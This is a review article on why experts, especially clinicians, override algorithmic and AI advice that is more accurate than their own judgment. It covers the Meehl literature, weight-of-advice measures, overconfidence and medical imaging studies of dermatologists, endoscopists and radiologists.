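# Expert Overconfidence and Harmful Overrides of More Accurate AI Systems

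## Expert judgment, algorithmic advice and what counts as an override

Professionals in many fields now receive a recommendation from an algorithm before they decide. A doctor sees a computer's diagnosis, a judge sees a risk score, and each usually makes the final decision. An override is a final decision by a person that differs from what the algorithm or AI system recommended for that case. It can correct the system's mistake or replace a right answer with a wrong one. Harmful overrides are a particular worry when the system is more accurate on average and the person rejecting its advice is an expert who overestimates her own accuracy. An expert here is someone whose trained occupation includes the judgment in question.

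A dermatologist examines a mole that a model trained on photographs of skin lesions has classed as benign. She thinks it is a melanoma and removes it, and the laboratory confirms the cancer. She was right about this patient, but she had to decide before the laboratory reported, so the result doesn't show whether she was right to override the model. That depends on how often the model is correct on moles like this one, how often she is correct when they disagree, and whether she knew something the photograph didn't show, such as that the mole had doubled in size since spring. She would not have been disputing the model's diagnosis if she had thought the mole was probably harmless and removed it for safety. If she had accepted the model's answer, the mole might never have been tested, so records of such cases can include outcomes for some decisions and not others.

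### Clinicians against formulas

Researchers were comparing experts with formulas long before machine learning. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 parolees in Illinois. For each man, he counted how many of 21 facts, such as the nature of the crime and the number of earlier offences, favoured success on parole. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, report that three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than this tally at predicting who would succeed and much worse at predicting who would fail. The psychiatrists also left a sizable share of the cases undecided, while the tally gave a prediction for every man.

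Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, turned such comparisons into a general question in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He asked whether a clinician who weighs the facts about a person in her head predicts better than a formula that combines the same facts by a fixed rule, when there are only a few possible answers. Meehl found about 20 studies. In all but one, the formula did as well as the clinicians or better, and Grove and Meehl later rescored the exception as a tie because its statistics were inflated.

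Meehl compared ways of combining facts, and the facts themselves can come from an expert. In an early study from 1941, Wittman used a scale to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. The scale added up 30 ratings, some of them highly interpretive judgments by psychiatrists. Among 139 patients who did not improve, the scale predicted the outcome correctly for 85% and the psychiatric staff for 49%.

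Extra information did not reliably make clinicians as accurate as statistical formulas either. In a 1943 study by Sarbin, college counsellors predicted new students' grades after interviewing each student and reading their test scores, a personality inventory and an eight-page personal record. The equation used only an aptitude score and the high-school record. The counsellors were about as accurate as the equation for women and significantly less accurate for men.

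The largest collection of such studies is *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), a meta-analysis, or pooled statistical comparison, of 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Mechanical prediction, meaning any fixed rule, statistical or not, was about 10% more accurate on average than clinicians' judgment. Grove and Meehl, who reported the results in advance, counted a study as decisive if the gap was at least about as wide as that between 50% and 60% correct. By that standard, 64 studies favoured the formula, 8 favoured the clinician and 64 were roughly even. The 8 had nothing obvious in common, such as a field or type of clinician, and training and experience made little difference to how clinicians fared against the formula.

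Grove and Meehl credit the 64 ties to the formula, since a formula is usually cheaper. For someone who cares only about accuracy, a tie means that nothing was lost by asking the clinician. On the other hand, the clinicians in most of the studies had all of the formula's information and more, which gave them an advantage. A 2006 meta-analysis by Ægisdóttir and colleagues found much the same pattern. Of 48 predictions, 52% favoured statistical methods, 38% were comparable and 10% favoured clinicians. Nearly all of this evidence compares a clinician working alone with a formula working alone, so it bears only indirectly on a clinician who sees the formula's answer and then decides.

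The classic explanation of why formulas tend to outperform clinicians is a 1989 article by Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl. A formula gives the same answer whenever it receives the same facts, whereas a clinician's answer shifts with fatigue, recent cases and the order in which the facts arrive. A formula fitted to past outcomes also weights each fact by how well it has predicted them. Clinicians often never learn how a case ended, so they have little basis for correcting their own weights. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey note in *Algorithm Aversion* that Dawes had by 1989 gathered a body of evidence that simple linear models, which multiply each fact by a weight and add up the results, outperformed experts at clinical diagnosis and at forecasting graduate students' success.

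### Better on average

All of these results concern averages over the same set of cases. The usual measure for probability forecasts is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over all cases. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not.

Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, uses this score to show why a statistical rule has such an advantage. Consider all the patients who look identical in the data, and let *q* be the share of them who turn out to have the disease. If everyone in the group receives the same forecast *p*, the average score is

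*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The best possible forecast is therefore *p* = *q*, the group's own rate. If 30 of 100 such patients are ill, a forecast of 0.3 for each scores 0.21, and no other single number does better. A clinician who forecasts 0.5 for each from the same data gets a worse score of 0.25.

The rule can still be wrong about a given patient. Thirty of the hundred are ill, and a clinician who said 0.9 for one of those thirty made a better forecast for that person than the rule did. If she can't tell the thirty from the rest, though, she does worse than the rule over the whole group. Suppose instead that she can see a sign the data omit, which marks out 20 patients, 16 of them ill, and leaves 80, 14 of them ill. If she forecasts 0.8 for the first group and 0.175 for the second, her score falls to about 0.15, well below the rule's 0.21. Facts about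 a case that the expert has and the system does not are her private information. If the system already makes the best use of the other facts, an accurate override has to draw on this private information.

Recht calls the contest between clinicians and statistical rules "a rigged game", because a procedure built to maximise the average can hardly lose once everyone agrees to judge predictions by their average. His argument assumes that the future resembles the past, and he points out that statistical rules become outdated as populations change, while some medical risk scores stay in use unchanged for decades. A clinician who knows that her patients differ from those in the original data therefore has a real reason to doubt the score. Grove and Meehl argue that a formula that beats clinicians by a wide margin elsewhere is unlikely to lose all of that margin in a new clinic, and that anyone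 who suspects it has can count its hits and misses over a few hundred cases. That seems the better answer wherever such a count is practical, but a clinic can rely on it only if it checks the score it adopts.

### The broken leg

Meehl himself supplied the most famous argument for overriding. In Grove and Meehl's version, a sociologist has an equation that gives a certain professor a 0.84 chance of going to the movies on a Friday night, but then learns that the professor broke his thighbone a few days ago and is immobile in a hip cast. Nobody would still use the 0.84 estimate. Researchers have since used the term "broken-leg case" for a case with a rare, decisive fact that the formula leaves out, which justifies departing from the formula. Each such fact may be rare, but there are many of them, and together they could cover a sizable group of patients.

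Clinicians see too many "broken legs", or exceptions that seem to justify overriding the formula. Grove and Meehl reach this conclusion by arithmetic. When the clinician and the formula agree, they are right or wrong together, so any difference in their overall accuracy comes from the cases on which they disagree. If they disagree on 50 of 200 yes-or-no cases, exactly one of them is right on each of the 50. If the clinician is right on 20 and the formula on 30, the formula is 5 percentage points more accurate overall. Since formulas are more accurate in many studies and clinicians hardly ever are, clinicians' departures from the formula must be wrong more often than right. The clinician tends to remember the 20 cases where overriding the formula would have prevented a mistake and overlook the 30 where it would have caused one.

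This proves a little less than Grove and Meehl first suggest. In the studies where clinician and formula were about equally accurate, the same arithmetic implies that the clinician's departures from the formula were right about half the time. Sometimes a clinician disagrees with the formula because she has noticed something special about the case. Often, perhaps usually, she has only weighted the same facts differently, or changed how she weights them from one day to the next. Grove and Meehl concede that her exceptions for true broken legs could be right more often than not, yet be hidden among the other disagreements. In that case, telling her to stop making exceptions would lower her accuracy further. They advised allowing exceptions but setting a high threshold for them. In 1996 they knew of no study that had separated the two kinds of disagreement.

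Meehl's hip cast example is persuasive because the person is almost certainly in a cast, and the cast will almost certainly rule out an evening out. A parole board that detects a change of heart in a prisoner can't be sure that the change is real or what effect it will have. Meehl's test for a clinician who says "this one is different" was to count how often she is right when she says so.

### Measuring how far people follow advice

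To study these choices directly, researchers commonly use a procedure called the Judge Advisor System. A participant makes a first judgment, receives advice, and then gives a final judgment. When the answers are numbers, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first).

If a person first estimates that a photograph shows 200 people, is advised that it shows 300 and settles on 240, they have moved 40% of the way to the advice, so the weight of advice is 0.4. A weight of 0 means they kept their first estimate, and 1 means they fully adopted the advice. The weight is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice. It is negative if the person moves away from the advice and above 1 if they move past it.

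Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, ran three online experiments of this kind with photographs of crowds. The advice was labeled as either the output of an algorithm trained on 5,000 images or the average guess of 5,000 people. In the first experiment, the weight of advice was about 0.11 higher under the algorithm label, although the advice was the true count under both labels. In the third, half of the advice was double the true number. Participants gave this bad advice less weight, and the reduction was larger under the algorithm label. A low weight can therefore reflect either a mistake or good judgment, and researchers need the true answer to tell which.

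When the answers are categories, such as benign or malignant, researchers report an override rate, which depends on whether they divide by all cases or only by initial disagreements. If a doctor reads 100 scans, initially disagrees with the model on 20 and keeps her own answer on 12 of those, her override rate is 12% of all cases and 60% of disagreements. Outside the laboratory, it may be possible to calculate only the rate for all cases, because doctors see the recommendation from the start and nobody records their initial judgment.

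### Reasons to override, and the opposite error

An expert may override a system because she reads the same facts differently and makes a different prediction, because she has extra facts, as with the mole that grew, or because she accepts the system's prediction but has a different aim. For example, suppose the model puts the chance of melanoma at 8% and the clinic's software recommends removal above 10%. If a missed melanoma is *k* times as bad as an unnecessary removal, removal is the better choice whenever the chance exceeds 1/(*k* + 1). The software's 10% threshold corresponds to *k* = 9. A dermatologist who thinks a missed melanoma is 19 times as bad will remove any mole with a chance above 5%, including this one.

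Accuracy is a fair test of an override based on a different prediction or extra facts, since the outcome shows who predicted better. It is the wrong test for the dermatologist with the lower threshold. Most of the moles she removes against advice will be benign, as she expected, so scoring her on correct diagnoses would penalize her for a policy she chose knowingly. A record of decisions alone does not show why an expert overrode the advice. Asking experts for their own probability as well as their decision would make it much easier to tell whether they disagree with the algorithm about the facts or about how bad each kind of error is.

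Refusing good advice also has an opposite, automation bias, which means adopting the system's output when it is wrong. For a question with two possible answers, the combinations are these:

| | The system is right | The system is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The expert adopts its output | Correct decision | Automation bias |
| The expert overrides | Harmful override | Useful override |

An expert who accepted every output would never make a harmful override but would repeat all of the system's errors, while one who overrode every output would avoid automation bias but lose every correct answer the system gave. The break-even point is between these extremes, where overrides gain as many correct answers as they lose.

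## Whether professionals discount algorithmic advice more than laypeople do

Expertise could plausibly both protect professionals from automation bias and make them more prone to harmful overrides. Experts know more about the cases, so they should catch more of a system's mistakes. They are also more likely to already have their own answer, and they may be reluctant to give it up. Researchers have mostly studied this by giving the same advice to people with more and less training and recording how each group uses it.

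### Security professionals and online participants

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, compared how much professionals and laypeople discount algorithmic advice when making forecasts. Their earlier experiments, with laypeople, went against the common belief that people distrust algorithms. In one, 202 participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph and then saw an estimate of 163 pounds. Those told that the estimate came from an algorithm moved 45% of the way toward it, while those told that it came from other people moved 30%.

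For their fourth experiment they recruited 70 national security professionals, most of them US government employees or contractors, through email lists on the subject. The comparison group was 301 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. Everyone answered four questions, saw advice on each and answered again. They guessed the weight of the person in the same photograph, and they gave the probability of three events:

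- Tesla delivering more than 80,000 battery-powered cars in 2016
- a North American country, the EU or an EU member state imposing sanctions over a cyber attack or cyber espionage before the end of 2016
- the United Kingdom invoking Article 50, the formal step for leaving the EU, before July 2017

Logg and colleagues expected the professionals to feel more expert than the laypeople on sanctions and Brexit, and neither group to feel expert on Tesla or the photograph.

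All participants received the same number as advice, but some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Both descriptions were fair for the three forecasts, because the number was the average forecast in a public forecasting tournament, and averaging is a simple algorithm.

The professionals gave the advice much less weight than the online participants did, by 0.60 standard deviations (d = 0.60) after adjusting for how familiar people said they were with algorithms. As in the earlier experiments, the online participants gave more weight to the algorithm than to people, while the professionals heavily discounted both. The two groups differed only slightly in how they responded to whether the advice was labelled as coming from an algorithm or from people (d = 0.23, p = 0.025). The experiment is therefore better evidence that these professionals discounted advice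 in general than that they particularly disliked algorithms. Logg and colleagues also cite a 2011 study in which practising attorneys gave less weight to advice about verdicts than law students did.

Logg and colleagues then compared the two groups' accuracy on the three forecasts. Their Brier score sums the squared errors for both possible outcomes, so it runs from 0 to 2 and is double the version defined earlier. The groups were about equally accurate when they believed the advice came from people, but the online participants were more accurate than the professionals when both believed it came from an algorithm. Logg and colleagues conclude that the professionals lost accuracy by discounting the algorithm.

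That conclusion is weaker than the finding about weight, because it depends on three events, and the advice was good for only some of them.

| Forecast | Advice | Outcome | Brier score of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla passes 80,000 cars | 20% | No (76,230) | 0.08 |
| UK invokes Article 50 | 54% | Yes, in March 2017 | 0.42 |
| Sanctions over a cyber attack | 12% | Yes, on 29 December 2016 | 1.55 |

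Someone who adopted all three forecasts would have averaged 0.68, which is worse than the 0.5 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. A professional who ignored the 12% forecast on sanctions was right to do so, at least in hindsight. Any accuracy that the online participants gained from the advice must have come from the Tesla question and perhaps the Brexit one. The 12% may still have been a sensible forecast, since the sanctions arrived two days before the deadline, but three outcomes are too few to tell good forecasters from lucky ones.

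The samples differed in more than expertise, as Logg and colleagues acknowledge. All but three of the 70 professionals were men, compared with about half of the online participants, and the professionals were seven years older on average. They could win an iPad, while the online participants could win $10. Any of these differences might affect how much weight people give to a stranger's estimate. Only 61 of the professionals answered all four questions.

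The photograph question is the only one where discounting the advice clearly reduced accuracy. The person weighed 164 pounds, so anyone who did not move all the way to the advice almost certainly made a worse estimate. But security analysts are not trained to guess weights, so this question shows more about how the professionals treated advice than about how they used their expertise.

### When a smaller weight is the right one

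A real expert should move less toward the same advice than a layperson would. If the recipient and the adviser are equally good and make independent errors, the best estimate is usually halfway between theirs, which is a weight of advice of 0.5. If the recipient's errors are typically half the size of the adviser's, the best weight falls to 0.2. Logg and colleagues' gap of 0.60 standard deviations would therefore be justified if the professionals were much better forecasters than the online participants, but not otherwise.

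Laypeople can also discount an algorithm too much even when they prefer it to a person. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues asked 671 people to make a visual estimate and then gave them advice. Some read that the advice came from one person chosen at random from 314, and others that an algorithm had produced it from all 314 estimates. The best weights are about 0.5 for the single person and close to 1 for the algorithm, because an average of 314 guesses is far more reliable than one guess. Participants gave the person a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm 0.34, so they relied more on the algorithm but fell much further short of the best weight for it.

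To show that people discounted advice too much, researchers need to know the correct answers and what each person would have answered without the advice. They also need enough cases to estimate how often the person and the system are each right. To show that experts discount too much and laypeople don't, they need both groups to judge the same cases with the same advice. Few studies meet all of these conditions, and the two medical studies that come closest both used diagnostic images.

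### Dermatologists and endoscopists

Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested 223 dermatologists with an average of 15 years' experience. Each dermatologist rated 24 skin lesions on a slider from "definitely benign" to "definitely malign", then saw the AI's rating next to their own and could move the slider. The researchers told them the AI was 80% accurate and made it wrong on 5 randomly chosen lesions. The dermatologists saw only images, so they had no extra information from examining or talking to the patient.

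The dermatologists kept their own answer in 1,732 of the 1,953 disagreements with the AI, almost regardless of who was right. In 1,384 of the disagreements, the dermatologist's first answer was wrong and the AI was right, and the dermatologists switched to the right answer in 139 of these (10%). In the other 569, the dermatologist was right and the AI was wrong, and they kept the right answer in 487 (86%). The AI was right in 72% of the 1,732 decisions in which they kept their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 64% to 65%, whereas adopting the AI's answer every time would have given 79%, so they discounted its advice too much on these images.

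Some features of the design exaggerate the figure of 10%. Küper and colleagues counted any rating between 41 and 60 as wrong, whatever the lesion. Some of the "wrong" first answers were therefore closer to "not sure", and a dermatologist who moved from 30 to 55 on a melanoma after seeing the advice got no credit for it. Moving from 38 to 45 on a benign lesion, meanwhile, turned a right answer into an error. The weight of advice doesn't depend on this cut-off, but it still averaged only about 0.1. The AI's errors also fell on easy and hard lesions alike, whereas a real system would probably make more of its errors on the hard ones. A dermatologist who saw the AI misjudge an obvious mole had some reason to doubt it on the others.

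Küper and colleagues had no lay group, so they compared dermatologists with each other. Those with more years in practice trusted the AI less and relied on it slightly less. Their own accuracy gave little reason for this. Before seeing the advice, the 161 dermatologists with more than five years' experience were right on 64.1% of lesions, and the 62 with less were right on 63.5%.

*Artificial Intelligence-assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025) compared specialists in Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can develop into cancer, with less specialised colleagues. Twenty-two endoscopists assessed 96 videos with and without an AI system that marked suspicious areas. Four were experts in the condition. The other 18 were not laypeople, since those who answered a survey reported an average of ten years in clinical practice.

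The two teams' published counts allow the same calculations for each group. The endoscopists' figures compare their first answers without the AI to their answers with it.

| | Dermatologists | Endoscopists, non-expert | Endoscopists, expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 5,352 | 752 | 282 |
| Right before advice | 64% | 68% | 71% |
| AI right | 79% | 85% | 85% |
| Right after advice | 65% | 75% | 74% |
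| First answer wrong, AI right: switched to the right answer | 10% (139 of 1,384) | 38% (70 of 183) | 28% (16 of 57) |
| First answer right, AI wrong: kept the right answer | 86% (487 of 569) | 71% (37 of 52) | 72% (13 of 18) |

The expert endoscopists were slightly more accurate than their colleagues at first, but they adopted correct advice from the AI less often (28% versus 38%). With the AI's help, their colleagues caught up. This matches the pattern Logg and colleagues describe, in cases where the advice was clearly better than either group. But the gap in adoption could easily be chance, because one of the percentages comes from only 57 decisions. When the AI was wrong, the two groups were about equally good at keeping a right answer, so the experts showed no advantage in spotting its mistakes.

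Roser and colleagues make a stronger claim, that experts were significantly more likely than non-experts to change a right answer to a wrong one even though the AI was right (p = 0.042). The claim depends on five decisions by experts and six by non-experts. A standard test on the 97 changes that examiners made when the AI was right gives exactly this p-value, but it treats the changes as independent, although a few experts made all of the experts' changes. Roser and colleagues attribute the 11 changes for the worse to algorithm aversion. But in all 11 the examiner had initially agreed with the AI, so the examiner may just have read the video differently the second time. Their interviews are more informative about algorithm aversion, because examiners often couldn't give a reason for disregarding the AI beyond saying that it "did not feel right".

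### Distrust of the label

An expert who keeps her own answer might distrust AI in particular or advice from anyone. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) separated these explanations by giving physicians the same advice under different labels. The study recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each physician diagnosed eight X-rays with written advice that was accurate for six and inaccurate for two. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the study labeled it as AI output in one condition and as an experienced radiologist's opinion in the other.

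Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from an AI. Other physicians also rated it lower, but the difference was smaller and not statistically significant. This is only modest evidence that the two groups differ in how much they distrust AI. The label did not significantly affect the accuracy of either group's diagnoses, and radiologists used the AI's advice about as much as a colleague's despite rating it lower. Surveys of professionals' trust in AI may therefore poorly predict how often they override it.

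Both groups did much worse when the advice was wrong. Among the internal and emergency physicians, 42% misdiagnosed both of the X-rays that came with inaccurate advice, compared with 28% of the radiologists. The radiologists were also more likely to reject both pieces of bad advice (28% against 17%). Gaube and colleagues call the physicians who were wrong both times "susceptible", but nobody diagnosed the X-rays without advice, so some of those physicians would have been wrong anyway. Radiologists read X-rays better, and they would have made fewer errors on these two cases even if both groups had given the advice the same weight. Without a no-advice comparison, the experiment also can't show whether radiologists discounted good advice too much.

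### Physicians who followed wrong advice

In some experiments physicians hardly discounted the AI at all. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, asked physicians to treat 60 imaginary patients who had an invented disease. An AI had classed half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The classification was worthless, because the drug worked no better for one half than for the other. The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether that patient had recovered, so they could have found out that the AI was wrong.

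In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients the AI classed as highly sensitive and to 56% of the others, so they withheld an effective treatment from many patients because of a meaningless label. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness at 70 out of 100 for the highly sensitive group and 51 for the others, although the correct rating for both was 50.

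In the second experiment, 118 physicians decided which patients should receive a drug that had no effect. Seventy percent of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others, and rated its effectiveness for the two groups at 68 and 47 when the correct rating was 0. Their choices hid part of the evidence, because a physician who prescribed at the average rate left only six or seven "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show clearly that such patients recovered just as often without the drug. But about 25 of the 60 patients went untreated overall, and most of them recovered, so a physician who compared treated and untreated patients could have noticed that the drug was useless.

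Vinas and colleagues accept that following the AI may have been reasonable. The disease was invented, so the physicians had no knowledge to check the classification against, and they were not told whether anyone had validated it. Physicians learn to follow established classification systems unless they have a strong reason not to. This could explain their prescriptions, but it is a weaker defence of their effectiveness ratings in the second experiment, because they had been told that the drug was not yet proven to work, and the AI had only sorted the patients.

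The experiments had no lay group, but Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern in a 2025 study of anonymous internet users, who saw classifications without an explicit AI label. They conclude that physicians rely on wrong classifications as other people do. However, the physicians were treating an invented disease, so they could not use their expertise and had no prior opinion. The dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study had an opinion about each lesion before the AI gave its own, and they hardly changed it. One explanation that fits both results is that professionals discount advice when they already have an answer and follow it when they don't. None of these studies tested this directly, and they differ in many other ways.

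### When laypeople are swayed and clinicians are not

Xu, Hu and colleagues studied both laypeople and physicians in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, posted as a preprint in 2025 and published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. In the preprint, 623 laypeople judged whether skin images showed melanoma or a harmless mole. Each saw 12 images, and the AI was right about 10 of them. Some participants saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the answer, similar images, or a written explanation from a large language model.

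On average, the AI raised laypeople's accuracy from 70% to 76%. Correct advice with a written explanation raised accuracy by 13 percentage points, and wrong advice with a written explanation lowered it by 21 points. When people saw only the AI's answer, correct advice raised accuracy by 9 points and wrong advice lowered it by 15. Laypeople found the explanations persuasive whether or not the AI was right.

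Written explanations still produced the largest overall gain, 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the answer alone, because the AI was right on five images out of six. If the effects per image stayed the same, written explanations would start to lower accuracy once the AI was right on fewer than about 61% of images. Deferring hurt laypeople's accuracy on the images the AI got wrong, but with a system this accurate it worked better than ignoring the AI. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that the people who deferred most were those who did worst without help. Weaker judges should give advice more weight, so the difference was at least in the right direction.

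The 153 primary care physicians had a harder task. They typed up to three possible diagnoses for images of skin conditions, and without the AI their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time. Xu and colleagues found that the physicians benefited from the AI and resisted its errors, even when a written explanation accompanied those errors. But the physicians had little accuracy to lose, so wrong advice could hardly have hurt them as much as it hurt the laypeople, who started at 70%. Xu and colleagues say the two tasks are not directly comparable.

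A fairer comparison comes from 320 medical students who did the same task as the physicians. They deferred to wrong advice noticeably more than the experienced physicians did, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department. Xu's explanation is that experts can check the AI's reasoning against what they already know, while novices may treat the reasoning as evidence. The physicians deferred to the AI more when they saw its suggestion before making their own diagnosis.

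The physicians' figures also suggest that they passed over a lot of good advice. Their first-choice accuracy rose by 21.5 points with the AI, to about 33%, but the AI was right in about 79% of the cases they saw. In at least 46% of cases, then, the AI offered the correct diagnosis and the physician didn't put it first. Their accuracy was about 60% when all three of their diagnoses counted, so they often listed the AI's answer without making it their first choice. Physicians can resist an AI's errors and still override it too often, so counting how often experts reject wrong advice isn't enough.

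### The wider medical literature

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians using AI. Ten of them examined whether expertise affected what clinicians did with the system's recommendations. Five found that experts agreed with the AI less often than non-experts did, and the other five found no clear relationship. The findings on attitudes were more consistent, with four of five studies showing that experts trusted the AI less or considered it less helpful than non-experts did.

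These counts do not show how large the difference is, because Jackson and colleagues conducted a scoping review, which maps the research on a question without estimating an average effect. A study that found "no clear relationship" may have missed a real difference because its sample was too small. The participants were all health professionals, and each study defined experts and non-experts in its own way, for example as specialists and residents. The review therefore provides evidence on whether more training goes with more discounting, but only indirect evidence on how professionals compare with laypeople.

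Jackson and colleagues also found that AI improved performance about equally for experts and non-experts in nine studies, more for non-experts in six and more for experts in two. A smaller gain for experts doesn't prove that they discounted the AI too much, since people who are already accurate have fewer errors for it to correct. The dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study still had many errors to correct, so that study is the clearest evidence here of professionals rejecting advice better than their own judgment.

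## Why experts rate their own judgment above the model's

The dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study kept their own answer in nearly nine out of ten disagreements with an AI that was more accurate than they were. Overconfidence may explain this, but the word covers several different mistakes, and not all of them lead an expert to reject good advice. Experts can also reject advice because they underestimate the model or because they will be held responsible for the outcome.

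### Three kinds of overconfidence

In *The Trouble with Overconfidence* (2008), Don Moore and Paul Healy distinguish three kinds of overconfidence. Overestimation means rating your own accuracy too high, as when a doctor who is right on 70% of scans thinks she is right on 80%. Overplacement means wrongly ranking yourself above another judge. Overprecision means being too sure that an estimate is close to the truth.

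Overestimation alone need not lead to an override. If the doctor knows that the model is right on 85% of scans, she still has reason to follow it, but if she believes it is right on only 75%, she has reason to override it. Wrongly believing that she is more accurate than the model is overplacement, which can come from an inflated view of herself, a low view of the model, or both. Her decision depends less on overall accuracy, though, than on who she thinks is right about the scan in front of her, and she may really be better than the model on some kinds of scan.

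Overprecision leads experts to give less weight to advice. Suppose a forecaster's typical error is 20 units and the model's is 10, and their errors are independent. The best weight for the model's advice is 20² / (20² + 10²) = 0.8. If she believes her own typical error is also 10, she will move only halfway toward the model's forecast, even though she doesn't think she is better than the model.

People who overestimate their own performance don't always rank themselves above others. Moore and Healy found that people tend to overestimate their scores on hard tasks while ranking themselves below others, and to do the reverse on easy ones. A survey that asks doctors how accurate they are may therefore not show whether they would trust their own judgment over a model's.

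### Seeing one's own reasons but not the adviser's

People discount even good advice from other people. Logg and colleagues report that people typically move 30–35% of the way toward another person's estimate, when halfway would usually be best. In 2000 the psychologists Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger suggested that this happens because people can recall the evidence behind their own estimate but usually see only the adviser's conclusion. An AI's output also often comes without reasons.

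In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) measured how people respond to such bare recommendations. They showed 377 US residents 160 photographs of faces and asked for the probability that each person was over 21. An AI assistant then displayed either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their estimates. On average, the estimates moved 7 percentage points toward the recommendation.

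Participants changed their estimates most when the AI's recommendation contradicted a strong belief, but rarely by enough to change sides. Linear fits to the data imply that someone certain of the opposite answer moved about 30 percentage points on average, which would leave them on their original side of 50%. In a yes-or-no decision, that person would still have overridden the AI.

The pattern was the same whether or not participants had information about the AI's training and accuracy. Kovach and colleagues don't treat the small movements as mistakes, because there is no single correct response to advice of unknown reliability. They didn't vary whether participants could see the AI's reasons, so the experiment doesn't test Yaniv and Kleinberger's explanation. Xu and colleagues' dermatology study comes closer to testing it, since laypeople followed the AI more when it gave a written explanation,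 even when the AI was wrong.

### Choosing between oneself and an algorithm

People may also favor their own judgment before they have any reasons for it. In Logg and colleagues' third experiment, 403 online participants were asked to estimate how a US state ranked, from 1 to 50, by number of departing airline passengers, with a bonus that depended on accuracy. Before seeing any information about the state, they chose which estimate would determine their bonus. Some chose between an algorithm's estimate and another participant's, and others chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own.

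When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% of participants chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own. Both groups had about the same confidence in the algorithm, so the difference came from their confidence in the human estimate. On average, participants rated their confidence in their own estimate at 2.86 and in another participant's at 2.53.

However, while these participants rated themselves above their peers on average, they rated the algorithm at 3.72, well above themselves. A third still bet on themselves. Some of that third may have rated themselves above the algorithm, which the average would hide. Others may have preferred to rely on themselves even though they expected to do worse. Logg and colleagues cite earlier research in which people followed their intuition while acknowledging that another answer was more likely to be right.

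Betting on oneself was the worse choice in this task. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people's estimates missed a state's true rank by about 9 places, while the model's estimates missed by about 4.5.

### Knowing more about the subject

Knowledge can make people more confident without making them more accurate than a simple rule. In a 1986 experiment by Hal Arkes, Robyn Dawes and Caryn Christensen, people tried to identify which baseball players had won a Most Valuable Player award, with a helpful rule to guide them. Those who knew the most about baseball used the rule less and did worse than those who knew a moderate amount. Dietvorst and colleagues describe this experiment as a rare empirical test in a literature that relied mostly on anecdotes.

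The baseball experts were fans who didn't pick award winners for a living. Still, the result shows how knowledge can backfire. Someone who remembers a player's season can think of reasons to treat that player as an exception, much as a clinician can see too many "broken legs". In 2005, Winston Sieck and Arkes also linked the neglect of decision aids to overconfidence, which they found hard to reduce.

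### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

An expert who works with a model will eventually see it fail. Dietvorst and colleagues tested how seeing a model fail affects people's choices in five studies with students and online participants. In the first, 361 people played business school admissions officers. They used facts from real students' applications to forecast how successful each student had been, as a percentile of the class. A statistical model made forecasts from the same facts.

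Some participants first made 15 practice forecasts and learned the true results. Others saw the model's forecasts and the results, a third group saw both sets of forecasts, and a fourth group skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether to be paid based on their own forecasts or the model's for 10 more students. Two later studies repeated the experiment with the airline task, and another study had people choose between the model's forecasts and those of a different participant.

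In all four of these studies, people who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it, even though it was more accurate. The human forecasters' errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in forecasts about students and 90–97% larger in forecasts about airline passengers. Across all five studies, 741 people saw both the human's and the model's results, and 610 of them (83%) saw the model do better. Even so, this group was among the least likely to choose it.

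Participants also rated their confidence in each forecaster from 1 to 5:

| Task and human forecaster | Model: no practice | Model: after seeing its results | Human: no practice | Human: after seeing their results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, oneself | 3.04 | 2.49 | 2.70 | 2.47 |
| Airlines, oneself | 3.40 | 3.34 | 2.85 | 2.90 |
| Airlines, oneself (repeat) | 3.75 | 3.34 | 2.92 | 2.78 |
| Students, another person | 3.30 | 2.86 | 3.11 | 2.79 |

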